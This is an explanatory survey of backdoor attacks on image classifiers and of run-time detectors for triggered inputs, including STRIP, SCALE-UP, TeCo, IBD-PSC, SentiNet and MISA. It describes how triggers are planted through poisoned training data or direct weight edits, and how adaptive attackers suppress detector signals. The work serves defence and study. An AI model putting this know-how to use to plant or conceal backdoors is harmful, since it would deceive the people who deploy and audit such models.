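# Detecting Trojaned and Anomalous Inputs to Image Classifiers, and Whether Model Patching Can Replace Detection

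## What a backdoored image classifier is, and what can be done about a suspect input

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns from example pictures that already have the right label. A backdoor, or Trojan, is an extra behaviour that an attacker plants in the network. The classifier labels ordinary pictures as usual, but when a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it returns the label the attacker chose.

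Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built the standard example in *BadNets*. Their network labels stop signs correctly unless a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note is on the sign, in which case it labels them as speed limit signs. They used 8,612 images of American road scenes, with signs classed as stop, speed limit or warning. A network of the same design trained without the backdoor classified 90.0% of clean signs correctly on average, compared with 89.3% for the backdoored one. With the yellow square added, 90.3% of stop signs were labelled as speed limit signs. When they put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

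Such a network's average accuracy on clean pictures is less than one percentage point lower than that of a network without a backdoor, so a buyer who tests it has little reason to refuse it. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A buyer might notice that drop by comparing the network with one that has no backdoor, but few buyers have one.

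In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ a clean image, $y$ its correct label, $T$ the operation that adds the trigger and $t$ the attacker's label. The attacker wants

$$f(x) = y \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(T(x)) = t$$

for as many clean images as possible. No real classifier satisfies either equation every time. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, write the second one more generally, with a target $c(y)$ that may depend on the true class. If $c(y)$ is the same label for every class, the attack is "all-to-one"; if each class moves to the next one on the list, it is "all-to-all". The stop-sign attack is narrower than either, because the attacker cares about a single source class. That matters for defence, since a test that expects the trigger to flip every class can miss a backdoor that flips only one.

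For a sticker, $T$ has a simple form, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, give as

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p.$$

Here $x$ is the grid of pixel values, and $p$ is a grid of the same size that holds the pattern, in this case yellow. The mask $m$ is a grid of zeros and ones, with ones where the sticker goes, so a small sticker has a mask with few ones. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The formula replaces the original pixels with yellow ones where $m$ is 1 and leaves them unchanged where $m$ is 0.

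### Triggers that are not stickers

Many defences look for a small patch, and attackers have found several ways around that. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a whole second image into the first:

$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

The pattern $k$ was a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise, and the number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. Every pixel changes a little, so there is no patch to find. A fainter blend is harder to see but triggers the backdoor less often.

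Nguyen and Tran's trigger warps the image slightly, along a fixed, smooth pattern of displacements, without adding any content. On a benchmark of 43 kinds of traffic sign, their network classified 98.97% of clean images correctly and assigned the attacker's label to 98.78% of warped ones. People asked to tell altered images from genuine ones misjudged 38.6% of the warped images, compared with at most 8.7% for each of four older types of trigger. A colour filter applied to the whole image, like those in photo apps, can also serve as a trigger.

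Ordinary objects can also be triggers. Chen and colleagues used a pair of glasses to make a face-recognition network identify anyone wearing them as the target person, while a different pair had no such effect. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven objects as triggers in 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers and found that four leading defences designed for digital triggers did not work against them. *DETOUR* (2026) uses a mug as the trigger to attack systems that locate and label several objects in one scene.

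Some evidence suggests that physical triggers can be unreliable. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that a trigger with a fixed appearance and position loses much of its effect when either changes, as happens in front of a real camera. *BadDet+* (2026) cites a similar finding for synthetic triggers on actual traffic signs. These mixed results may arise because physical triggers work mainly when the attacker has prepared for changes of angle, distance and place, as the designers of the mug attack did. Gu and colleagues' Post-it test shows that a physical trigger can work, but it used only one stop sign, so it provides little evidence of how often such triggers work.

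### How a backdoor gets in

The attacker may have no direct access to the network. Chen and colleagues assumed an outsider, or a dishonest employee, who can slip a few mislabelled pictures into the training data but doesn't know the network's design or the rest of the data. With about 50 such pictures in a collection of some 600,000, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

A dishonest trainer has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues describe a customer who sends a network design and a dataset to an outside firm, gets back the trained weights (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour) and checks the network's accuracy on held-out images. The firm can do whatever it likes during training. Downloading a finished network from a public collection carries the same risk, and retraining it for a new task may not remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored network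 for American road signs on Swedish ones, the backdoor weakened but still worked. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones, a gap of 13 points, compared with 2.5 points for a network without a backdoor retrained the same way.

Someone with access to the finished weights can also insert a backdoor by editing them directly. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that does this to a 200-class network in 73.3 milliseconds. Inspecting the training data will not reveal the backdoor, because the attack does not change the data.

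Almost all of this comes from laboratories. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a multi-year programme on the problem called TrojAI, which *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) introduced with the same example of a yellow square on a stop sign. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), states that hidden triggers are not currently turning up in the wild. Reese and colleagues warn against taking comfort from that, which is reasonable because a model whose backdoor has never been triggered looks from the outside like a model without one.

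### Triggered, adversarial and out-of-distribution

A triggered image is one of several kinds of input that can cause an image classifier to give a wrong answer. A single photograph of a stop sign is enough to illustrate the differences between them.

The backdoored network classifies a photograph of the sign with the yellow square on it as "speed limit". This photograph is a triggered input. The sticker only activates a fault that somebody put in the network.

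An attacker can also fool a network whose training nobody tampered with. The attacker studies the finished network and computes a pattern of small pixel changes, or a specially printed sticker, that makes the network misclassify this photograph as "speed limit". The altered image is called an adversarial input. Gu and colleagues describe the weaknesses that such inputs exploit as bugs in non-malicious models. They also point out that whoever plants a backdoor can choose what the sticker looks like, whereas the look of an adversarial sticker depends on where the network happens to be weak.

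The third case can occur without an attacker. Wet snow covers most of the sign, and the training pictures contained no snow. The photograph is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs in kind from the training pictures. The network still returns a label, perhaps with high confidence, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures no longer indicates whether the label is right.

A second network, trained separately and without a backdoor, helps distinguish these cases. It should classify the sign with the yellow square correctly. The adversarial pattern may affect it, since some such patterns transfer between networks. The snow will probably cause problems for both networks.

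These categories are harder to separate in practice. Reese and colleagues note that, judged by behaviour alone, a patch that flips the label could be a trigger or an adversarial pattern, and that attackers can use adversarial patterns as triggers. Clean networks also learn shortcuts from their training data that an attacker can exploit like planted triggers ("natural Trojans"). Some networks are bad at one class, and that alone regularly caused false alarms in TrojAI. The cause may not matter much for a check that only has to decide whether to trust one answer, and "anomalous input" covers all three cases. But the cause matters a great deal for repair, because removing a planted behaviour does not fix errors caused by snow.

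### Three questions and four responses

People often confuse three questions whose answers can differ: whether the training data is poisoned, whether the model is backdoored, and whether a particular image contains a trigger. Yu and colleagues sort defences along the same lines, into data-level, model-level and input-level methods.

Poisoned data does not always produce a backdoored model. *Deep Learning Backdoors* describes attacks that add the trigger to some pictures of the target class and leave every label correct. When less than a quarter of that class was altered, the backdoor hardly formed. An attacker can also create a backdoor without poisoned data, by editing the model's weights. A yellow square on a stop sign has no special effect on a model without a backdoor, and nearly every image that a backdoored model receives will be harmless. Knowing that a model contains a backdoor therefore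 does not tell its owner which images to distrust.

TrojAI concentrated on whether a model has a backdoor, because organisations that buy or download a model seldom see its training data. Once a system is in use, every incoming image raises the question of whether it contains a trigger.

The owner's most direct response to a suspect image is to have the system reject it, giving no answer and passing the case to a person or a backup. This suits a door lock better than a car approaching a junction. It also requires input-level detection, because the system has to identify which images to reject.

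The owner can instead purify the image, for instance by blurring it or covering the suspicious region, and then classify the result. This can work without first judging whether an image is suspect, if the owner purifies every image and accepts some damage to clean ones.

Patching changes the model's weights, not the image, to disable the trigger while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour. Reese and colleagues expect every patch to reduce clean accuracy somewhat, which brings no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and they see no guarantee that a patch removes the whole backdoor. Purification and patching both count as mitigation because they aim to produce the right answer on a triggered image, whereas rejection gives no answer.

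The last resort is to discard the model and train or buy another. Reese and colleagues call this "often impractical and undesirable" for a model that was expensive to make, and the replacement may come through the same supply chain.

### Measuring attack and defence

The same few measures appear throughout the research, and an example helps explain them. Suppose a tester has 1,000 clean images of various signs and 200 images of stop signs that carry the trigger, which the attacker wants classified as "speed limit". A separate detector gives every image a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, which the tester can set strictly or loosely.

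| Outcome | Clean images (1,000) | Triggered images (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier gives the right label | 950 | 15 |
| Classifier wrongly answers "speed limit" | 10 | 180 |
| Classifier gives another wrong label | 40 | 5 |
| Detector flags the image, strict threshold | 10 | 100 |
| Detector flags the image, middle threshold | 50 | 170 |
| Detector flags the image, loose threshold | 200 | 190 |

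Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly. For example, 950 correct labels out of 1,000 is 95%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images to which the classifier gives the attacker's label, so 180 out of 200 would be 90%. Papers on repair usually report both, and some combine them into one score, such as the Defense Effectiveness Rating.

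A defence can lower the ASR without restoring correct answers. If a patch turned all 180 of those answers into "warning sign", the ASR would fall to zero, but the car would still not recognise the stop sign. It is therefore useful to measure the share of triggered images with the right label as well, here 15 of 200. A smaller problem is that *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines ASR over the whole test set, including images that already belong to the target class. On a balanced test with ten classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%. Leaving those images out avoids the problem.

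At the middle threshold, the detector's true positive rate, the share of triggered images it flags, is 170 of 200, or 85%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean images it flags, is 50 of 1,000, or 5%. A looser threshold raises both. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines, and adding the two corners where the detector flags nothing and everything, gives an area of about 0.94. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

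TrojAI settled on AUROC as its main measure for detection, but the task was to tell backdoored models from clean ones. A high AUROC on that task is not evidence that a method can detect triggered images.

A detector with a good AUROC can still be unusable, because real triggers would be rare. If one image in 10,000 carries a trigger, then in a million images the detector at its middle threshold would catch 85 of the 100 triggered ones and raise about 50,000 false alarms, close to 600 for every catch. If each alarm means a rejected image, the defence may do more harm than the attack. This is a large part of the appeal of repairing the model once, which avoids the need for alarms.

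### What it would take for patching to replace detection

Patching can replace detection only if the patched model $g$ classifies clean images correctly, $g(x)=y$, about as often as the model did before the patch, and classifies triggered images correctly, $g(T(x))=y$, about as often, whatever trigger the attacker planted. The patch must therefore work on triggers the defender has never seen. It must also work on backdoors that no efficient test of the model can find, which cryptographers have shown to exist. A low ASR on one known trigger is much weaker evidence than a patch would need to meet this standard.

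The claim is that after the patch, the owner no longer needs a run-time check for the backdoor. Detection can still play a part before the patch, since a single flagged image may be what alerts the owner to the problem. The claim also covers only triggered inputs, so an owner who worries about adversarial stickers or snow may still want a run-time check for those.

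## Testing whether a prediction changes when the image is disturbed

An owner who still needs a run-time check has to judge each image as it arrives, often with little more than the image and the model. The oldest checks rerun the classifier on deliberately damaged copies of the image to see whether its answer is too stable. Overlaying another picture on a clean photograph of a stop sign, or brightening the photograph until the lettering washes out, eventually changes the classifier's answer, because the answer depends on the sign. The yellow square overrides the sign, so the backdoored network keeps answering "speed limit" as long as the square survives the damage.

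This reasoning assumes that the trigger works on any background and survives disturbance better than the rest of the image. Both assumptions hold for a sticker that changes the prediction for images of every class, but either can fail for other triggers. A backdoor that affects only stop signs needs the stop sign to be visible, so the prediction may change once another picture covers the sign. A trigger that slightly warps the whole image may be destroyed by a disturbance that leaves the picture recognisable, and the prediction then changes sooner than it would for a clean image.

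### Blending in other images: STRIP

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, describe STRIP, which dates from 2019, as the first detector of triggered images that treats the model as a black box. The defender can send it images and read its answers but cannot look inside. STRIP does need the probability that the classifier gives to every class, as well as a held-out set of clean images. For an incoming image $x$, the defender goes through these steps:

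1. Draw $N$ clean images at random and blend each of them with $x$, pixel by pixel.
2. Run the classifier on the $N$ blends and record the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ that it gives to the $M$ classes each time.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and average it over the blends:

$$H_n = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} H_n.$$

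4. Flag $x$ if $H$ falls below a threshold.

Suppose the classifier divides its probability evenly over five classes, 20% each. The entropy is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. If the blend instead contains a trigger, suppose the classifier puts 98% on the attacker's label and spreads the other 2% evenly over the nine remaining classes. The 98% contributes 0.03 bits and the rest 0.18, so the entropy is about 0.2 bits.

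The formula averages the entropy of each prediction, so it does not measure whether the label changes from one blend to the next. If a classifier gave 98% to a different class for every blend, the average entropy would still be 0.2 bits. STRIP therefore works only if blending makes the classifier unsure, and some classifiers give confident predictions for almost any input.

STRIP's designers tested it on handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. With 100 blends per image and a threshold that rejected 1% of clean images, it missed 1.85% of the triggered digits in the worst case and none of the triggered photographs or signs. Ten blends were enough for the signs. The check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the classification.

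The designers also tested a trigger that worked on only seven of the ten classes. Clean and triggered images still had visibly different entropies, but a defender who had never seen a triggered image would not have known where to set the threshold between them. They left backdoors that work on only some classes to future work, and the stop-sign attack is one of these.

STRIP did worse against newer triggers. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) measured an AUROC of 0.989 for STRIP against a sticker on CIFAR-10, but only 0.475 against the warping trigger and 0.498 against ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in every image. The last two scores are no better than chance. Liu and colleagues got 0.283 against another attack that tailors its trigger to each image. A score that far below 0.5 means predictions on triggered images were usually less stable than those on clean images,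 the opposite of the pattern STRIP relies on.

### Multiplying the pixels: SCALE-UP

Many commercial services return a label and no probabilities. For that setting, Guo and colleagues multiply every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cut off anything above the maximum, and count how many of the five copies keep the original label:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{n \in \{3,5,7,9,11\}} \mathbf{1}\big[f(nx) = f(x)\big].$$

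The bracket equals 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes, and a high total is suspicious. The disturbance is severe. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.1 rises to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, and every pixel above 1/3 reaches full brightness at the first step.

Guo and colleagues prove that a triggered image keeps the attacker's label under this scaling, but only for an idealised model and as the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones. Real attackers poison far fewer images, so the experiments matter more than the theorem. In one experiment, only 0.4% of the training images carried the trigger, and the attack worked less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP still reached an AUROC above 0.95 on the triggered images for which the attack succeeded.

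On CIFAR-10, the check scored 0.971 against a sticker, 0.918 against the warp and 0.945 against ISSBA, without using any clean images. A second version does slightly better by using 100 clean images per class to correct for some classes keeping their labels more easily than others. The scores were lowest against a trigger made from an adversarial pattern that covers the whole image, at 0.816 on CIFAR-10 and 0.763 on Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. The check slows classification by about 5% if the classifier can process all the copies at once.

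Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *IBD-PSC* that the arithmetic fails in some cases because no pixel can get brighter than white. A white sticker disappears once everything around it has turned white, and the label changes as a clean image's would. A clean image made up of only black and white pixels does not change at all, so it keeps its label and looks triggered.

### Comparing kinds of damage: TeCo

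Liu and colleagues dropped the assumption that triggers are robust. They noticed that the prediction for a triggered image tends to be very robust to some kinds of corruption and very fragile under others, whereas the prediction for a clean image changes at about the same severity under most kinds. They attribute this to the network learning the trigger as a shortcut that does not survive every kind of corruption.

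The TeCo detector applies 15 standard corruptions, such as added noise, to an image at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the level at which the predicted label first changes, or 6 if it never does. The suspicion score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. In a made-up example with four corruptions, a clean image's label might change at levels 3, 3, 4 and 4, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered image's label might change at level 1 under two corruptions and never change under the other two, which gives values of 1, 1, 6 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2.5.

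TeCo needs only the classifier's predicted labels and no clean images. Its AUROC averaged 0.943 across five datasets, four network designs and seven attacks. It did well against the warp and the image-specific triggers that defeated STRIP. Oddly, its lowest score, 0.682, was against a plain sticker, on CIFAR-10 with a small transformer-based network.

It is also too slow for uses such as driving, because one image can require 75 extra classifications. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) timed it at 1.8 to 4.3 seconds per image on a modern graphics card, compared with less than a tenth of a second for SCALE-UP.

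### Disturbing the model instead: IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues scale up part of the model rather than the image, because weights, unlike pixels, have no maximum value. They use the model's batch-normalisation layers, which standardise the signals passing through the network, then multiply them by a learned number $\gamma$ and add another, $\beta$. The defender copies the model, makes both numbers 1.5 times as large in the last few of these layers, and keeps adding layers until the copy misclassifies more than 60% of 100 clean images. The defender then makes four more copies, each with one more scaled layer than the last. The suspicion score is the average probability that the five copies assign to the original model's prediction, and an image that scores above 0.9 is treated as containing a trigger.

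Hou and colleagues justify this test by proving, under simplifying assumptions, that large enough signals push a backdoored network towards the attacker's label whatever the input. A clean image then loses its original label, while a triggered image keeps the attacker's label it already had. This poses a problem for clean images that really belong to the attacker's class, because they would keep their label too. In practice, most such images change to other classes, which Hou and colleagues describe as unexpected and do not explain.

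IBD-PSC needs full access to the weights, so it does not suit a model reached only through a commercial interface. It also needs batch-normalisation layers, which many transformers lack. *PSBD* (2024) disturbs the model differently, by randomly switching off some of its units. This tends to change the predicted class of clean images but not of backdoored ones.

Hou and colleagues ran all four detectors on the same CIFAR-10 attacks, with these AUROCs:

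| Trigger | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 0.931 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Sticker, prepared for physical changes | 0.884 | 0.969 | 0.748 | 0.972 |
| Second image blended in | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.998 |
| Warp | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.923 | 0.984 |
| Generated separately for each image | 0.962 | 0.967 | 0.909 | 0.983 |
| Faint hidden pattern (ISSBA) | 0.364 | 0.942 | 0.901 | 1.000 |

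IBD-PSC is the only method that doesn't score poorly in any row, and it scored at least 0.94 against the same kinds of attack on traffic signs and on a 200-class set of larger photographs. Some of the other methods' scores conflict with earlier results. SCALE-UP scored 0.672 against the warp here but 0.918 in its own paper. STRIP scored 0.962 against triggers generated for each image, but 0.283 when Liu and colleagues tested it on the same dataset with a closely related network. STRIP's designers also reported perfect separation on a Hello Kitty blend, though by a tiny margin, with the lowest entropy of any clean image at 0.0035 bits and the highest of any triggered image at 0.0024.

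The results evidently depend a lot on how the backdoored network was trained. In all three cases, the lower number also comes from a paper proposing a rival detector. That doesn't make it wrong, but it calls for caution, as does the near-perfect column that IBD-PSC reports for its own detector.

### Where to set the threshold

A working detector needs a single threshold, and the defender usually has only clean images for choosing it. STRIP measures the entropy of many clean images, fits a normal curve to the results and sets the threshold at the point below which 1% of the curve lies. On CIFAR-10 with one trigger, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. The 1% point is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, or about 0.27, and the STRIP paper reports a threshold of 0.28.

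The prediction with 0.2 bits of entropy in the example above would set off that alarm. It would not do so on handwritten digits, where the threshold was 0.026 bits. The digit classifier made such confident predictions that even clean images averaged only about 0.2 bits. Each model therefore needs its own threshold.

Liu and colleagues tried using TeCo without clean images by fixing its threshold at 1 for every model. On average, it then correctly classified about 79% of images as clean or triggered, but only 65% for one type of network on Tiny ImageNet. An average AUROC of 0.943 might lead a buyer to expect much higher accuracy.

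Setting thresholds on unrelated clean images can also cause more false alarms than expected. Huang and colleagues set the threshold for each of their two scores three standard deviations above the mean on a small set of unrelated photographs, which should limit false alarms to about 0.15% per score. With 128 nature photographs, the actual rate ranged from 0.17% to 5.94%, depending on the model. With 64 photographs of food, it reached 20% on one model.

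SCALE-UP also allows only six possible scores, because it uses five copies. If a fifth of clean images get the top score, the defender cannot choose a false-alarm rate between zero and 20%. *IDEA* (2026) reports this problem in tests of adapted detectors on AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The testers used 1,000 clean steps to set the threshold, aiming for 1% false alarms. SCALE-UP's threshold landed on the maximum score, so it never raised an alarm. STRIP caught 93.7% of the triggered steps when the trigger was a patch, but at most 16.9% for the other kinds of trigger.

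How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens to the rejected image. At an entrance that checks 1,000 faces a day, a 1% false alarm rate means a guard has to let in ten people by hand. Hou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP flagged between 19% and 29% of clean CIFAR-10 images outside the attacker's class. At that rate, the guard would have to let in roughly 200 to 300 people.

The false positive rate was higher within the attacker's class, at 54% to 94%. If that class were "speed limit", the system would refuse to read more than half of all genuine speed limit signs. IBD-PSC had a far lower rate against most attacks, with 0.2% for the sticker, but against the warp it flagged 69% of clean images in the attacker's class and 8% of the others. With ten equally common classes, that is about 14% of all clean images. The AUROC in the same experiment was 0.984, so a reader who saw only that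 headline score would have little reason to expect so many false positives.

### When the attacker knows the test

All four detectors look for a side effect of the backdoor, and an attacker who controls the training can try to suppress it. Abbasi and colleagues note that triggers tailored to each image, or able to survive transformations, evade run-time tests of this sort. Each detector's designers also attacked it themselves. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467 against an attacker who knew how it worked, but a little random noise disabled the resulting trigger. An attacker who knew how STRIP worked could make its test give similar results for clean and triggered images. However, clean images then had an average entropy above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, and the owner could tell from this that something was wrong with the model.

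TeCo's results are less reassuring. Against ISSBA on CIFAR-10, its AUROC dropped from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack still succeeded 92% of the time and clean accuracy fell only from 93% to 90%. The same attack did not evade TeCo on two other datasets. IBD-PSC was the most robust, and its lowest score was 0.819, against the warp. The detectors' own developers ran all these tests and had an interest in good results, so a determined outsider might have more success against the detectors.

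### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, *TED++* (2025) still listed IBD-PSC as one of the two most effective defences. Since then, the whole family has performed poorly in tests in new settings. *RPP* (2026) varied how evenly the training images were spread over the classes. With equal classes, IBD-PSC caught between 69% and 99% of triggered images across ten settings. When the largest class had 200 times as many images as the smallest, it caught between 30% and 56% and flagged 18% to 30% of clean images. STRIP never caught more than 23%. Real collections are rarely balanced, so class imbalance may be a bigger practical problem for these defences than any unusual trigger.

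Vision transformers, which split an image into patches and weigh them against one another, have replaced older networks for many tasks. Huang and colleagues tested SCALE-UP and TeCo on three backdoored transformers that return labels. SCALE-UP falsely flagged 31% to 65% of clean images, and TeCo 40% to 62%. Neither method works on a model that writes captions, because such a model returns no fixed label to compare.

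The newer detectors mostly extend the idea to cases like these. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) presents TRACE, for systems that locate several objects in a scene. TRACE changes the background and the foreground separately. It treats an object as suspicious if the prediction for it stays the same across unusually many backgrounds or changes unusually easily when the foreground does.

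BackdoorIDS (2026) covers up more and more of the image and tracks how the model's internal summary changes, rather than the predicted label, so it also works on captioning models. In tests by Huang and colleagues, it caught 96% of triggered images on a captioning model, with a 16% false-alarm rate. But it caught only 5% when the attacker put the backdoor in the final layer, after the point where the summary is taken.

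In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reverse the original test. Their detector, TRIM, divides the image into regions, repaints one region at a time and checks whether the predicted label changes. If it does, that region may hold the trigger, so TRIM keeps it repainted and classifies the image again. TRIM needs only predicted labels and no clean images. The lowest attack success rate with TRIM was 1.16%, and the highest clean accuracy was 87.87%.

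Repainting the stop sign would also change the label of a clean photograph, so TRIM skips large regions, assuming that they contain the main object. A small genuine object could still be mistaken for a trigger, and a large trigger could be missed. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also acknowledge that a weaker trigger can go unnoticed beside a dominant one, since removing only the weaker trigger does not change the label.

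Huang and colleagues' detector, DetectViT, reads the weights that a transformer assigns to each image patch during a single ordinary classification, without disturbing the image. Several sets of these weights, called attention heads, work in parallel and normally focus on different places. A sticker trigger draws nearly all the heads to the same spot, while a trigger blended faintly into the image leaves some sharply focused and others diffuse. DetectViT caught every triggered image on one model with a false alarm rate of 0.17%, and 91% on the model with the backdoor in its final layer, with a false alarm rate of 6%. On classifiers, it took about a hundredth of a second per image, most of it spent on the classification itself. It cannot detect a backdoor whose trigger is a natural but unusual feature of the scene, and Huang and colleagues say the same of the other run-time detectors.

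## Using attribution maps to find and remove the trigger

DetectViT works because a sticker draws a transformer's attention heads to one spot. Several older defences look for that spot with an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region by how much it contributed to the model's answer. On the photograph of the stop sign with the yellow square, a good map for the answer "speed limit" is bright over the square and dark elsewhere. The defender can then test the bright region or cut it out. Related methods attribute an answer to trusted examples or use attribution to judge a whole model. Mudjacking, a repair method, uses attribution to find the trigger in an image that a user has reported.

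### Computing the map

Convolutional networks pass an image through layers of small filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter responded strongly. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine the feature maps of the last such layer into one map for a chosen class $c$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

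Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $A_{ij}^k$ is its value at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid, and $y^c$ is the network's raw score for class $c$. The derivative measures how fast that score rises as the value at one position increases. Averaging it over the grid gives a single weight $\alpha_k^c$ for the feature map. ReLU replaces negative totals with zero, so the attribution map shows only evidence for the class.

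Suppose the layer has two feature maps, one that responds to the lettering on the sign and one that responds to yellow squares. The backdoored network gives them weights of −0.2 and 0.9 for "speed limit". The maps have values of 5 and 0 over the lettering, so their weighted sum is −1, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. They have values of 1 and 4 over the sticker, so the sum there is 3.4. The Grad-CAM map is therefore bright at the sticker and blank at the word "STOP".

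The map is coarse. A common network design has a 14 × 14 grid in its last convolutional layer, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients, which scores individual pixels. The method addresses a weakness of plain gradients. For example, the function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient gives $x$ no credit, although raising $x$ from 0 to 2 changed the output. Plain gradients have the same problem when a network is already certain of "speed limit", because making the sticker slightly yellower doesn't change the output.

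The remedy is to start from a neutral baseline image $x'$, usually black, and add up the gradients on the way from there to the real image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

$F$ is the network's output for the class, $x_i$ is one pixel value, and $\alpha$ moves the picture from black (0) to full brightness (1). In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the path give a good approximation of the integral.

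The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. If the probability of "speed limit" is 0.01 for a black image and 0.95 for the sign with the sticker, the scores add up to 0.94, and a defender would hope to find most of that on the yellow square. But a pixel that equals the baseline gets a score of exactly zero, so with a black baseline, a black sticker would not show up at all.

### Confirming that a region carries a trigger

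Clean images have bright regions in their maps too, so the defender needs a way to tell a trigger from an ordinary object. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, do this by pasting the region onto other images:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label and keep every position that scores at least 15% of the maximum.
2. Split the image into segments, classify each one, and take the two most confident labels other than the predicted one. Subtract the maps for those labels from the first map, which trims away parts of the real object.
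3. Paste what remains onto 100 clean images and count how many of them now get the suspect label.
4. Paste random noise of the same shape in the same places and record the classifier's average confidence.

The noise serves as a control, because a large region changes many labels simply by covering parts of the image. If noise of the same shape leaves the classifier confident but the region itself flips most of the labels, the region's content must be responsible. SentiNet measures the classifier's confidence under noise and the number of labels the region flips. It fits a curve around the pairs of values from clean images and flags any input that falls well outside it, so the defender doesn't need an example of an attack.

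On a backdoored face-recognition network, SentiNet caught 365 of the 368 triggered images that had fooled the network and flagged about 0.3% of clean ones. It did much worse on Gu and colleagues' backdoored road-sign network, using a yellow flower as the trigger, where it caught 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and flagged 13% of clean stop signs. Chou and colleagues blame the coarse attribution map, which had only 12 × 12 cells in this network and so included parts of the sign around the flower.

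SentiNet also works on networks without a backdoor, because its paste test does not distinguish between a planted weakness and a natural one. It caught 98.5% of images containing an adversarial patch that makes an ordinary network classify them as a toaster, with 4.8% false alarms. In video of a printed copy of the patch next to a banana, it caught 93.7% of the frames.

*MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021) keeps the paste test but uses finer maps and adds a screening step. It computes the map with a method related to integrated gradients and passes it to a one-class support vector machine, which is trained only on maps of clean images and learns a boundary around them. If a new map falls outside the boundary, MISA extracts every pixel whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean and inserts those pixels into 100 clean images. It flags the input if at least half of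 those images switch to the suspect label.

The paste test distinguishes triggered images from clean ones almost by itself, and the support vector machine adds less than its place in the design suggests. To avoid missing unusual triggers, Kiourti and colleagues set the support vector machine so loosely that it flags about 70% of clean images. On 23 traffic-sign networks, skipping it raised the detection rate from 97.8% to 99.4% and the false alarm rate from 12.7% to 19.1%.

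MISA was tested on about 400 backdoored networks, trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. The triggers included squares, random shapes, scattered pixels, noise, photo filters and "smooth" patterns that vary gradually across the whole image. Averaged over the four datasets, MISA caught 97% of images with a fixed trigger but also wrongly flagged 15.5% of clean images. Its AUROC was 0.96.

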